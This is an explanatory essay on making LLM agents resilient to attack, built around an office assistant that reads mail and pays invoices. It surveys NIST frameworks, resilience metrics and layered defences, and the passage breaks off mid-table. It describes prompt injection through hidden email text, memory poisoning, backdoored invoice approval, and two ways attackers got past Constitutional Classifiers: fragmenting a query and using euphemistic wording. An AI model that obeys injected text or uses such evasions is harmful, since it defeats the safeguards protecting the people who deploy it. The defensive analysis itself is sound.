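# Resilience engineering for AI systems: layered defence, monitoring and recovery under attack

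## What it means for an AI system to be resilient

A resilient AI system keeps its most important security functions working during an attack, limits the damage when a defence fails, and afterwards returns to a state that people can trust. The system includes the model, the software around it, the data and tools it can reach, its permissions, and the people who use it, and an attacker can start from any of these. Engineers developed most of the ideas behind resilience for computer networks and dangerous machinery, well before language models existed, but applying them to learned components raises some new difficulties.

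One example will serve throughout. A company gives its staff an office assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text of its own. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and sends payments. Because it acts through tools over many steps, it is an agent. Much of what it does is convenience, but there are some things it must go on doing even under attack, and these are its security functions:

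- send money only to payees, and in amounts, that an authorised person has approved
- keep the contents of mail and files from people who have no right to them
- take orders from its users, and not from text it comes across while working
- refuse requests that company policy rules out
- keep an accurate record of what it read and did
- stop when a responsible member of staff tells it to

Drafting replies is not on the list because people can write their own mail if the assistant stops drafting for a day. The list also doesn't specify which part of the system must enforce the rules. For example, an approval step in the payment software can enforce the rule about money even when an attacker has completely fooled the model.

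### The attacks

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help it should refuse. An employee who wants a convincing forged invoice might ask for one as "material for a fraud-awareness course". A universal jailbreak is a single framing that works across many different requests.

In a *prompt injection*, the user is innocent and the attack is contained in material the assistant processes. For example, a supplier's email might include a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The assistant has to read the email to do its job, and the language model receives both the hidden line and the user's request simply as text.

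*Data poisoning* means planting harmful examples in training data, or in a store that the system reads from. Someone drops a file into the shared folder with false bank details for a real supplier, and next month the assistant looks the supplier up. Many agents also keep a memory of past sessions, which an attacker can poison too. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attack called MINJA that writes into an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. (That is the rate of getting the entries in, which need not be the rate at which they later do harm.)

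A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, the assistant might handle invoices properly except those with a certain string in the reference field, which it marks as approved. Some backdoors are hard to train away. Chu cites work on single-neuron attacks that survive the usual training on human feedback.

Finally, an attacker can steal the assistant's *credentials*, the passwords and keys it uses to log in to the bank, and then doesn't need to fool the model. Attackers can also steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it has learned. They can then run a private copy without the company's safeguards and search it for jailbreaks for as long as they like.

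When these attacks take effect matters as much for resilience as how they work. Chu sorts them by whether they act within a single call to the model, within a session, across sessions, or from within the weights once triggered. An input filter may catch a jailbreak as it happens, but it won't remove a malicious note that entered the assistant's memory three weeks ago, and restoring the assistant from last week's backup would restore the note too. Evidence on the last two kinds of attack is thin, and Chu found no benchmark that tests them among the 116 papers in the survey. Chu did the sorting without a second coder, and the survey's opening "production incidents" read more like scenarios than documented cases, so the survey is more useful as an overview of research than as a record of what attackers have done.

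### Why a model resists ordinary patching

When ordinary software pays an invoice twice, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible, change them, and reason about what the change does. Patches can still fail, and few programs come with any proof, although proofs are possible for small, critical pieces of code.

A language model has no such lines. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs on many examples look right, and nobody writes down the rule by which the assistant tells an instruction from a quotation. If the assistant obeys the white text in the supplier's email, the developer can train it further on that email and others like it, or put a filter in front of it. Either way, the developer is working from known examples and hoping the improvement carries over to the enormous number of others an attacker could create by rephrasing the instruction, translating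 it, encoding it or spreading it over two emails. Further training can also change the assistant's behaviour in situations the developer was not checking.

Testing the repair gives only limited assurance that it works. Suppose the developer runs $n$ independent attacks against the repaired model and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so after a thousand failed attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.997^{1000}$) of succeeding at least once. This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that real attacks come from the same pool as the tests, whereas a competent attacker looks for attacks the developer didn't think of.

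Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar judgement in *R²AI*, a position paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, about safety measures that developers add after building a model, such as fine-tuning, adversarial testing and guardrails. They grant that these measures work against known risks but call them "reactive, brittle, expensive". The highest of their five levels of safety is reserved for systems that can prove their own guarantees mathematically, a future goal that nobody can yet achieve for an assistant that reads arbitrary mail.

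Repair is still worth doing because it closes known holes and makes the attacker work harder, but a developer cannot responsibly treat the repaired model as finished. It is safer to assume that some input will still fool it, and to consider what the rest of the system does when that happens.

### From survivable networks to NIST's four goals

In January 1997 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University told a US presidential commission that security measures suited to mainframes and small networks were not effective for the Internet (Ellis, Fisher and colleagues, 1997, *Report to the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection*). The institute called what was missing *survivability*. *A Case Study in Survivable Network System Analysis* (Ellison, Linger and colleagues, 1998) defines it as a system's capability to fulfil its mission, in good time, despite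 attacks, failures or accidents. Survivability rests on three capabilities: resistance (repelling attacks), recognition (detecting them and judging the damage) and recovery, which here includes keeping essential services going during the attack and limiting the damage, as well as restoring full service later.

The analysts studied Sentinel, a program for managing the treatment plans of mental health patients. They first went through six normal uses of the program with its developers and asked which had to survive an intrusion. Only looking up a treatment plan had to, because a clinician facing an emergency with a patient's medication needs the plan at once. Entering new plans or changing the membership of a care team could wait for hours or even days. They judged the plans themselves to be the only essential asset. They then wrote five intrusion scenarios and traced each one through the program's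 components. In one scenario, an intruder swaps the patient identification on two valid plans. In another, a passer-by sits down at a terminal that someone left logged in. The analysts called a component a "softspot" if it was both essential and open to compromise, and they asked how the design would resist, recognise and recover from an attack on each one.

The exercise works much the same way for the office assistant. Its essential asset is the money in the account, and perhaps the confidential files. Its obvious softspot is the model, which takes in text from strangers and also issues payment orders. The Sentinel case also illustrates the need to keep the essential list short, since a company that declares every feature essential has not decided what to protect first.

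A second line of work came from people who study accidents. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the 2006 collection *Resilience Engineering*, which gave the field its name. Its contributors studied how people and organisations keep hazardous operations going by adjusting to surprises, and they distrusted explanations that blame only a broken part or a careless operator. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident happens when nothing in the system enforces a necessary constraint, even if every component works as designed. The poisoned supplier email fits this description well. The mail reader fetched the email, the model followed an instruction in it, and the payment tool made the payment, but no part of the system enforced the rule that instructions come from users.

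Progress on networks was slow. As late as 2010, Sterbenz, Hutchison and colleagues (2010) could write that people widely recognised the Internet as not sufficiently resilient, survivable or dependable. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, divide the history of computer security into five periods: loose protection of isolated machines from the 1970s, defence of a network's perimeter from the 1990s, detection and response from the 2000s, anticipation of attackers from the 2010s, and in the 2020s a resilience-oriented period in which AI takes part in the defence. As an account of common practice this is plausible. As a history of ideas it puts resilience too late, given that the Sentinel analysts were planning for penetrated systems in 1998. (Li and Zhu do say that the periods overlap.)

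The standard definition of resilience for computer systems now comes from Volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) defines cyber resiliency as an ability "to anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to adverse conditions, stresses, attacks, or compromises". Each of the four verbs is a goal. NIST's glossary entry for the term repeats the definition and adds that the purpose is to let an organisation reach its objectives in a contested environment.

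| Goal | What it asks for | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Informed preparedness, including plans for attacks and newly found weaknesses | Staff know who can cut the assistant off from the bank, and have practised doing it |
| Withstand | Essential functions continue despite the attack | A hidden instruction fools the model, and still no unapproved payment goes out |
| Recover | Functions return, during the attack or after it | Staff clear the poisoned notes from memory, replace the keys, and give back payment rights in steps |
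| Adapt | Functions and their supports change as threats, technology or operations change | After a new kind of fake invoice, any change of bank details needs a second approval |

A system can withstand an attack that nobody has noticed, as Ross and colleagues point out. For example, a cap on payments works the same whether or not the company knows of the attack. Recovery is mostly a problem of trust, because staff who restore a function have to judge how far they can rely on it. An intruder may also use the confusion during recovery to get a new foothold.

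Ross and colleagues base these goals on the assumption that a capable adversary will breach the defences and stay, perhaps for months or years before anyone notices, or perhaps without ever being detected. The adversary may also come back after being evicted. Ross and colleagues borrow freely from the methods of accident researchers but differ from them on this point. Resilience engineering typically assumed disruptions that people could detect, whereas an intruder has every reason to stay hidden or to make the damage look like human error.

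Ross and colleagues had in mind skilled, well-funded groups that pursue one target for a long time. The assumption holds for the office assistant simply because anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in front of the model. The company wants this, because an assistant that reads only trusted mail would be of little use. The attacker's words are therefore inside the system from the first day, without a break-in.

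The NIST approach needs one adjustment. It prioritizes the mission, and Ross and colleagues accept that a system may have to run for a while in an unsafe or insecure state so that essential work can continue. That can be the right choice for a hospital or a power grid. But the functions on the assistant's list are themselves security functions, and a company under attack will usually prefer making no payments for an afternoon to making payments it cannot verify.

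### Robustness, resistance and resilience

*Robustness* is the ability to keep behaving correctly on hostile or unusual inputs. It is only one part of resilience, so a less robust system can be more resilient if its failures do much less damage. In an example with invented numbers, hidden instructions fool one version of the assistant once in a thousand attempts, and that version can pay out the whole of an account that holds $500,000. They fool a second version once in a hundred attempts, but it can send no more than $200 at a time without a human signature. Over a thousand attempts, the first version would be fooled once on average, and that one failure could lose $500,000. The second would be fooled ten times on average, but those ten failures would lose at most $2,000 in total, provided that the signature step itself holds.

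People who write about resilience disagree on whether it includes keeping attackers out or begins only once they are in. Ellison and colleagues included keeping them out, making resistance one of the three capabilities of a survivable system. A definition from the US Committee on National Security Systems, which Ross and colleagues reproduce, also begins with the ability to "resist". A working group of the International Council on Systems Engineering starts later, with the capability to "absorb the disruption", then recover to an acceptable level and stay there. The NIST publication leans towards inclusion. One of its eight specific objectives is to prevent or avoid an attack, although "resist" is not among the four broader verbs above them, and the publication warns that prevention is feasible only under restricted circumstances.

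Writers on AI have the same disagreement. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, describes resilient systems as able to withstand unexpected adverse events and, where necessary, to degrade safely and gracefully. It treats resilience, the return to normal function, as one part of security, which also includes avoiding attacks and protecting against them. Ross and colleagues instead write that, on one common definition, security overlaps with cyber resiliency but does not include all of it. The term *adversarial resilience*, as applied to agents, covers withstanding, detecting and recovering from attacks that exploit what an agent can do. This definition includes detection, which the NIST goal of withstanding an attack does not require. It leaves adaptation to accompanying practices, such as repeated adversarial testing.

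Sun and colleagues separate the terms most sharply, as the title of their paper, "resistant and resilient", suggests. They define resistance as the capacity to withstand known threats and resilience as the capacity to recover, adapt and improve when unforeseen ones arrive, and they want both in a system that keeps repairing itself. These definitions conflate the difference between known and unknown attacks with the difference between stopping an attack and recovering from it. A known attack can succeed, as the thousand-attempts arithmetic shows, and the company then has to recover from it. A payment cap, on the other hand, limits the loss from attacks that nobody has yet invented.

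The definition of resilience is partly a matter of vocabulary, but it affects what people measure. If resilience means only recovery, an assistant that attackers compromise every day still rates well if it is running again within hours. If strong resistance is enough, a vendor can report a low attack success rate without showing that anyone could find a poisoned memory entry or revoke a stolen key. A broad definition that includes both robustness and recovery avoids these mistakes, as long as people measure each part separately. For the office assistant, they would measure how often a hidden instruction fools the model, how much money can leave the account when it does, and how long the company needs before it can trust the assistant with the account again.

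## How resilience differs from a fixed list of security controls

Buyers and regulators more often ask whether a system has the security measures on a list, and seldom ask for measurements like these. Each security measure, such as encrypting stored files or logging every payment, is called a *control*. The best-known catalogue is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which has more than a thousand controls, counting variants, in twenty families. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, US federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, require contractors to implement 800-53.

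For the office assistant, control-based security goes roughly like this:

1. The company rates how much harm a failure would do and takes the matching starter set from the catalogue. (NIST has sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.) It then adds or drops controls to suit the assistant.
2. Engineers put the controls in place. They log payments, require a second factor at login and write an incident plan.
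3. An assessor goes down the list, reads the plan, inspects the settings and marks each control as satisfied or not.
4. A senior official approves the system for use on the strength of those marks, or an outside body issues a certificate.

A fixed list of controls is useful because a customer can write it into a contract, two suppliers can compare their results, and an engineer who works through several hundred items is less likely to forget one that is tedious but important.

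Doubts about relying on a fixed list of controls are older than language models. Ross and colleagues open their NIST publication with a passage from NASA's 2011 *System Safety Handbook*. NASA wrote that engineers used to consider a system safe once they had searched for hazards as thoroughly as they could and attached a control to each one. NASA judged that this had worked reasonably well for known risks but was becoming inadequate as systems grew more complex.

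### Where the two approaches part

A fixed list of controls specifies measures, such as "keep a log of all payments", and a company can meet that requirement even if nobody reads the log. A resilience requirement specifies a result, such as "if an attacker controls everything the model writes, no more than $2,000 leaves the account without approval, and staff can restore normal approvals within four hours."

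Ross and colleagues call resiliency an *emergent* property, one that belongs to a whole system rather than its parts. Suppose the assistant has a payment log, a spam filter and a human who approves each payment, and all of them work. But the approver sees only a one-line summary of the invoice, written by the model. A hidden instruction can then make the model describe a fraudulent invoice as the monthly paper order, and an assessor who checks the controls one by one would find nothing wrong.

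The assumptions about the attacker differ too. The people who compile a list work from the weaknesses they know about, and assessors tacitly assume that the system was not already compromised when they arrived. Resilience engineers assume that the attacker will get in and may be there already. Ross and colleagues give the example of an intruder who has compromised the tools that programmers use to build software and can insert malicious code without touching the source. A system built with those tools could have every control on the list and still contain the malicious code. A company that downloads a model with a backdoor in its weights is in much the same position.

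The date of a security assessment matters more for AI systems than for most software. A certificate describes the system on the day it was assessed. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in June, the results from March describe a different assistant, even though the list of controls around it hasn't changed. Attackers also keep learning, even if nobody changes the system. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, a monograph on mobile networks, similarly distinguish resilience from fault tolerance that engineers configure in advance. A standby machine that takes over when the main one breaks deals well with an isolated hardware fault, but it is little use when a faulty update reaches every site at once or when attackers target the management interface that both machines share. They want operators to watch for trouble continuously, contain it, move work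 elsewhere and then revise their defences based on what happened.

Finally, the two approaches differ in what they count as a failure. An assessor counts any missing or defective control, whereas a resilience engineer does not necessarily count a breach unless a security function drops below a tolerable level or stays down too long. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system. An assistant that lacks a required control may still be resilient if another part of the system stops every unapproved payment, while a fully certified assistant may still make a fraudulent payment.

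### Putting a number on a security function

Let $Q(t)$ be the level of one security function at time $t$, from 0 when it has failed completely to 1 when it works fully. For the payment rule, $Q$ could be the share of unapproved payment orders that the system would stop at that moment. A simple measure of resilience over a period of length $T$ is the average level:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T Q(t)\,dt$$

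Farooq and Zhu work with the shortfall instead. They divide time into steps and add up the lost performance from the onset of a failure, $t_f$, to recovery, $t_r$:

$$L = \sum_{t=t_f}^{t_r}\left(1 - \frac{Q_t}{Q_{\max}}\right)$$

If $Q_{\max}$ is 1 and the function works fully the rest of the time, then $R = 1 - L/T$.

In this invented example, which covers one week (168 hours), companies A and B run the same assistant with the same controls: a payment log, an alert for unusual payments, an approval step and a written incident plan. The same assessor has passed both companies. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, an attacker sends each company an email containing a hidden instruction.

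At company A, the approval step relies on the model's own summary of each invoice, so it now stops only 20% of unapproved orders. The alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, so staff don't see it until nine on Monday morning, and they need another twelve hours to fix the problem. At company B, the payment software checks bank details against a stored list of suppliers, which still stops 60% of unapproved orders, and an on-call engineer fixes the rest by six on Saturday morning.

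| Company | $Q$ during the attack | Duration | $L$ (hours of function lost) | $R$ over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 72 hours | 57.6 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.6 | 9 hours | 3.6 | 0.98 |

A loses sixteen times as much as B, because its shortfall is twice as deep and lasts eight times as long. A would gain more from responding faster than from strengthening its approval step. If it kept the weak step but responded in nine hours, $R$ would rise to 0.96. If it copied B's check on bank details but still took 72 hours, $R$ would reach only 0.83. Nobody noticed the attack for the first 60 of those 72 hours, which suggests that A would gain most from having someone read the alerts. This can't be seen from the list of controls, since both companies have an alert.

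$R$ depends heavily on the period chosen. Over a full year, A's bad weekend gives an $R$ of 0.993, which would look good in an annual report. $L$ doesn't have this problem, so a company should report both, along with the time to detection and the time from detection to recovery. Farooq and Zhu track those two delays separately for a similar reason. No single number can distinguish a system that fails often and recovers quickly from one that fails rarely and stays down.

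For the assistant, $Q$ has to describe the security function itself, so uptime is unsuitable even though servers already record it. A's assistant answered every request throughout the weekend, including the attacker's, so its uptime was 100%. If B's engineer had switched the assistant off for those nine hours, no unapproved payment could have gone out, yet B's uptime for the week would have fallen to about 95%, below A's. Farooq and Zhu can reasonably build $Q$ from measures such as data rate and delay, because the purpose of a mobile network is to carry traffic. The company also needs a separate figure for how much useful work the assistant does, because an assistant that is permanently off has a perfect record on unapproved payments.

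$Q$ is harder to measure than uptime. Staff can estimate it by sending harmless test orders through the system, or reconstruct it afterwards from logs, but both methods tend to overestimate it. A system that stops 60% of test orders may stop none of an attacker's orders if the attacker has worked out which kind gets through, and the recorded $Q$ stays at 1 during an intrusion that nobody finds.

### Harm that an average hides

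Suppose the company hosts its own model, and a thief copies the weights in the hour before staff fix the vulnerability. If $Q$ measures how well the weights are protected at each moment, it is 0 for that hour and 1 for the other 167. That gives an $R$ of 0.994, which is better than B's. Because $R$ is an average over time, it treats the theft as a short interruption, even though the thief keeps the copy permanently.

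Farooq and Zhu propose two further measures that help a little. The first, *residual deficit*, is the shortfall that remains after recovery. It reflects the theft if the company defines $Q$ as whether the weights are still secret, because $Q$ then never returns to 1 and $R$ keeps falling as the period gets longer. The second multiplies the shortfall at each moment by a cost, which can be very high for the hour of the theft. This requires someone to estimate the cost of stolen weights, and the result is only as accurate as that estimate.

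For irreversible harm, it is probably better not to average. The company can state the worst loss that a single failure could cause, set a limit on it, and report that next to $R$. The same caution applies to combining several security functions into one score. A score that lets excellent record-keeping offset leaked customer files is hard to defend. Farooq and Zhu allow composite scores but want the weights disclosed, because they reflect priorities that people may disagree about.

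### Techniques for building resilience

The NIST publication describes fourteen techniques that engineers can use to achieve a required result. Ross and colleagues define these as classes of technologies, processes or practices that serve one or more resilience objectives. They published in December 2021, before companies commonly gave language models access to mailboxes and bank accounts, so the office assistant examples below are extrapolations. The last column follows their account of which techniques depend on detecting the attack.

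| Technique | Idea | In the office assistant | Needs detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Separate parts by importance and trust | The component that reads outside mail cannot reach the bank | No, if fixed in advance |
| Privilege restriction | Give each part only the rights it needs | Payment rights cover known suppliers, up to a cap | No, unless rights change during an attack |
| Realignment | Remove functions and connections that the mission does not need | The assistant loses its unused web browser | No |
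| Diversity | Avoid having one flaw everywhere | Ordinary code, not a second model, checks bank details | No |
| Redundancy | Keep protected spares | Staff can approve payments by hand from a separate supplier list | No |
| Non-persistence | Keep things only as long as needed | Each task starts with a fresh session and a short-lived key | No |
| Substantiated integrity | Check that critical parts are uncorrupted | Software compares the weights and stored notes with signed records | No, and it can reveal tampering |
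| Unpredictability | Change things in ways an attacker cannot foresee | Staff review a random sample of payments | No |
| Deception | Mislead the attacker | A fake supplier record raises an alarm if anything uses it | No |
| Coordinated protection | Make the defences work together | The approver sees the original invoice next to the model's summary | No |
| Adaptive response | Change course when trouble appears | An alert suspends payment rights | Yes |
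| Analytic monitoring | Look for signs of attack | Software searches the record of tool use for odd sequences | It is detection |

Many of these techniques work without detecting an intruder because their designers assume the intruder is hidden. This is also a good reason to set the assistant's permissions before looking for a sophisticated detector.

Some of these techniques work less well for AI systems than they appear to, because engineers devised them for conventional computers. Redundancy protects a server against a crash, but two copies of the same model will usually follow the same hidden instruction. Diversity should work better, although models from different developers have learned from much of the same text and may share weaknesses. A signed record can prove that a weights file is identical to the one the developer released, but the released file may already have contained a backdoor.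 A fresh session removes whatever an attacker planted in the last one, but the assistant will pick up the false bank details again if they are in the shared folder.

Ross and colleagues say that each organisation should choose and adapt the fourteen techniques according to its needs and threats, rather than follow them as a recipe. Adopting all fourteen does not make a company resilient, and an assessor who ticked off "diversity" and "deception" would be treating the techniques as a list of controls.

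### What official texts ask for

NIST is working on two documents for AI systems, one organised by outcomes and one by controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) uses the outcomes from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which groups them into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Profile applies these to securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Only the first area concerns the office assistant.

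The Profile is voluntary for most organisations and offers recommended considerations in place of requirements, as the law firm Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) explains. One of its recommendations is that the relevant teams should know which business outcomes rely on AI and be able to respond when an AI system makes an error. Recovery is thus an outcome in its own right, if a small one: it takes up six of the 72 pages of tables, against twenty for governance. (Page counts are a crude guide, and the general Framework also has few recovery outcomes.)

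The Profile remains unfinished. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which NIST listed in August, still describes the next draft as future work. Participants at that workshop in January asked how stable the Profile would be over time. Keeping guidance stable is a problem for anyone who writes it about attacks on AI, and the problem is worse for detailed lists than for broad outcomes.

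The second document is a set of *control overlays*. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the controls that matter most and explaining how to apply them. In January 2026 NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of an overlay for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no finished overlay when NIST updated it that month. NIST also plans overlays for generative AI and agents, which the office assistant would need, and a mapping from the catalogue to its guidance for AI developers.

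Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve robustness. These requirements are close to resilience, but the Article sets no figures, such as a maximum recovery time or loss. Much will depend on European standards still in preparation. The Act presumes that providers who follow the official standards comply, so those standards could bring back a fixed list of controls.

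Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An assistant that answers mail and pays invoices probably falls into neither group.

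### Catalogues already contain response and recovery

People who work with control catalogues may object that the contrast is unfair because "fixed list" describes lazy auditing rather than the method itself. SP 800-53 has families of controls for incident response and contingency planning, including recovery objectives and tests of the plans, and a control for continuous monitoring. NIST's companion procedure, SP 800-37, makes monitoring a separate step after the official has approved the system. It also tells assessors to judge whether controls operate as intended and produce the desired outcome, not just whether they exist.

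Much of this is right. Ross and colleagues expect engineers to build resilient systems out of SP 800-53 controls, and list the ones that directly support resiliency in an appendix. Farooq and Zhu count automatic checks against a security baseline among a resilient network's *proactive* measures, which act before an attack. Nobody could build B's defences without controls, and a company that followed NIST's procedure carefully, with realistic exercises, would have much of what a resilience engineer wants.

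One remaining difference is in which controls companies select. The catalogue has controls for non-persistence and for using a variety of technologies, but NIST includes neither in any of its three starter sets, so a company can implement the entire high-impact set without considering either.

Resilience also requires different evidence from a list of controls. Assessors mostly judge controls one at a time, and companies A and B both passed. A may even have met its own recovery objective, if its contingency plan set one of 72 hours. To tell the two companies apart, someone has to attack the whole system, or wait for a real attack, and record how far each security function's performance drops and for how long.

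Incident plans may also be wrong for AI. Staff following a plan written for ordinary servers will restore the last backup, including any poisoned memory. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), proposes updating the agency's main guide to incident response and concludes that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Some participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The report summarises expert opinion, and nobody at the workshop tested existing plans against real incidents, but it carries weight because NIST publishes the most widely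 used catalogue of security controls.

Measuring results also takes effort and money. Someone has to define $Q$, pay skilled people to attack the system and resist choosing a period that makes $R$ look good. A small firm with no second factor at login will gain more from properly implementing an ordinary list of controls than from studying its recovery curve in detail. For anything that can move money, the company can keep the catalogue and rewrite the requirements that matter most. The assistant's entry would replace "the organisation has a contingency plan" with limits on how much money may leave without approval while an attacker controls the model, how long staff may take to notice, and how long they may take to restore the approval step.

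## The layers that protect an AI system

Whether a company can meet such limits depends on what stands between an attacker's email and the bank. Suppose an employee in the accounts department tells the office assistant, "Pay the invoice that Harlow Paper sent this morning." The invoice is real, but someone has broken into Harlow's mail account and added white text like that in the earlier example, telling the assistant to forward invoices to an outside address. The request can meet seven layers on its way. (Few companies will have all seven, and one that rents its model controls only some of them.)

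### One request, layer by layer

The first layer is *account checks*. Login software checks who is making requests and how often, then accepts or rejects each one. This takes the employee a few seconds. The checks don't stop the author of the email, who never logs in, or anyone who has stolen the employee's credentials.

An *input classifier* is a guard classifier that reads text before the assistant's model does. It finds nothing wrong with the employee's sentence, so it is only useful here if it also reads the email once the assistant fetches it. It costs extra computation on every text, plus some false refusals. It can also miss a great deal. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tried three detectors of injected instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, chat and office tasks while reading material with planted instructions. All three produced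 many false alarms and many misses. (The detectors were rivals to a defence of their own.)

The *model's own training* comes next, and largely determines whether the model obeys the white text. This layer adds no computation per request, but a model trained to be wary will refuse some legitimate requests. Its main weakness is that an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since replaced. Injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

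A *probe* is a small formula that scores harmfulness using activations, the large sets of internal numbers the model computes while it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs only about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a probe trained to detect one kind of harm may be useless for another, and the paper's probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Adding a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

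An *output classifier* checks the model's output as it is written and can stop it mid-sentence. It takes about as much compute as an input classifier of the same size, and it misses answers in coded language. In the Harlow case, the output is a payment order and an instruction to the mail program, and neither looks harmful as text.

*Permission checks on tool calls* are ordinary software that compares the name and arguments of each call with a set of rules. If the rules for paying an invoice don't include sending mail, the software blocks an attempt to forward mail, whatever led the model to try it. Someone has to write the rules, and the rules will sometimes block legitimate work. The checks don't prevent harm from permitted calls, such as a payment below the cap to a false account, and they don't help if the assistant tells the employee something untrue without making a tool call.

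Finally, *isolated execution* confines programs that the assistant runs to a closed environment with its own copy of a few files and only the network connections the company allows. If the invoice is a spreadsheet that contains malicious code, the code can damage only that copy. Isolation adds start-up time and the work of moving files in and out. It cannot stop harm done through an allowed route, including the payment itself, and the isolation software may have flaws.

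Classifiers, probes and the model's training all depend on text, or on numbers computed from text, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. Permission checks and isolation limit what the system can do regardless of the text.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the layers that judge text to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, then invited 405 people to break a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least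 half the detail an unguarded model gave.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a lighter version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They tested this version only against automated attacks. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The red-teaming result therefore comes from a different system than the figures for added refusals and computation.

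In their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways around the paired classifiers that further testing revealed. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. The attacker can also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looks innocent to a classifier that reads only the answer. These disguises also make the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

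Their remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier can recognise the flavourings more easily when it also reads the instruction to use them. However, the classifier reading the answers was now a larger model, and computation rose by half.

To bring the cost down, they put a cheap classifier in front. It reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges on to the thorough one. Let the thorough classifier cost 1 unit per exchange and the cheap one $c$, and let $f$ be the share of exchanges passed on. The average cost is then

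$$C = c + f$$

The first classifier used about a third as much computation as the thorough one ($c \approx 0.33$) and passed on about 10% of traffic ($f \approx 0.10$), so $C \approx 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, less than half the computation needed to read everything thoroughly. The arrangement saves computation whenever $f < 1 - c$, which here means the first classifier must pass on less than two-thirds of the traffic.

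The first stage can also flag some harmless requests by mistake, because flagged exchanges go to the thorough classifier instead of being refused outright. But it has to catch nearly all the harmful ones, since any attack it misses never reaches that classifier.

In the final system, a probe replaces the cheap classifier. With $c$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, $C \approx 0.055$, about an eighth of 0.43. The probe computes

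$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

where $\psi_t$ holds the model's activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ come from training. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged $z_t$ over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not condemn a whole answer. They also gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise training would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. For the exchanges passed on, the system adds 0.55 of the probe's score to 0.45 of the classifier's. The combination outperformed either alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, apparently because the probe and the classifier make somewhat different mistakes.

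| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
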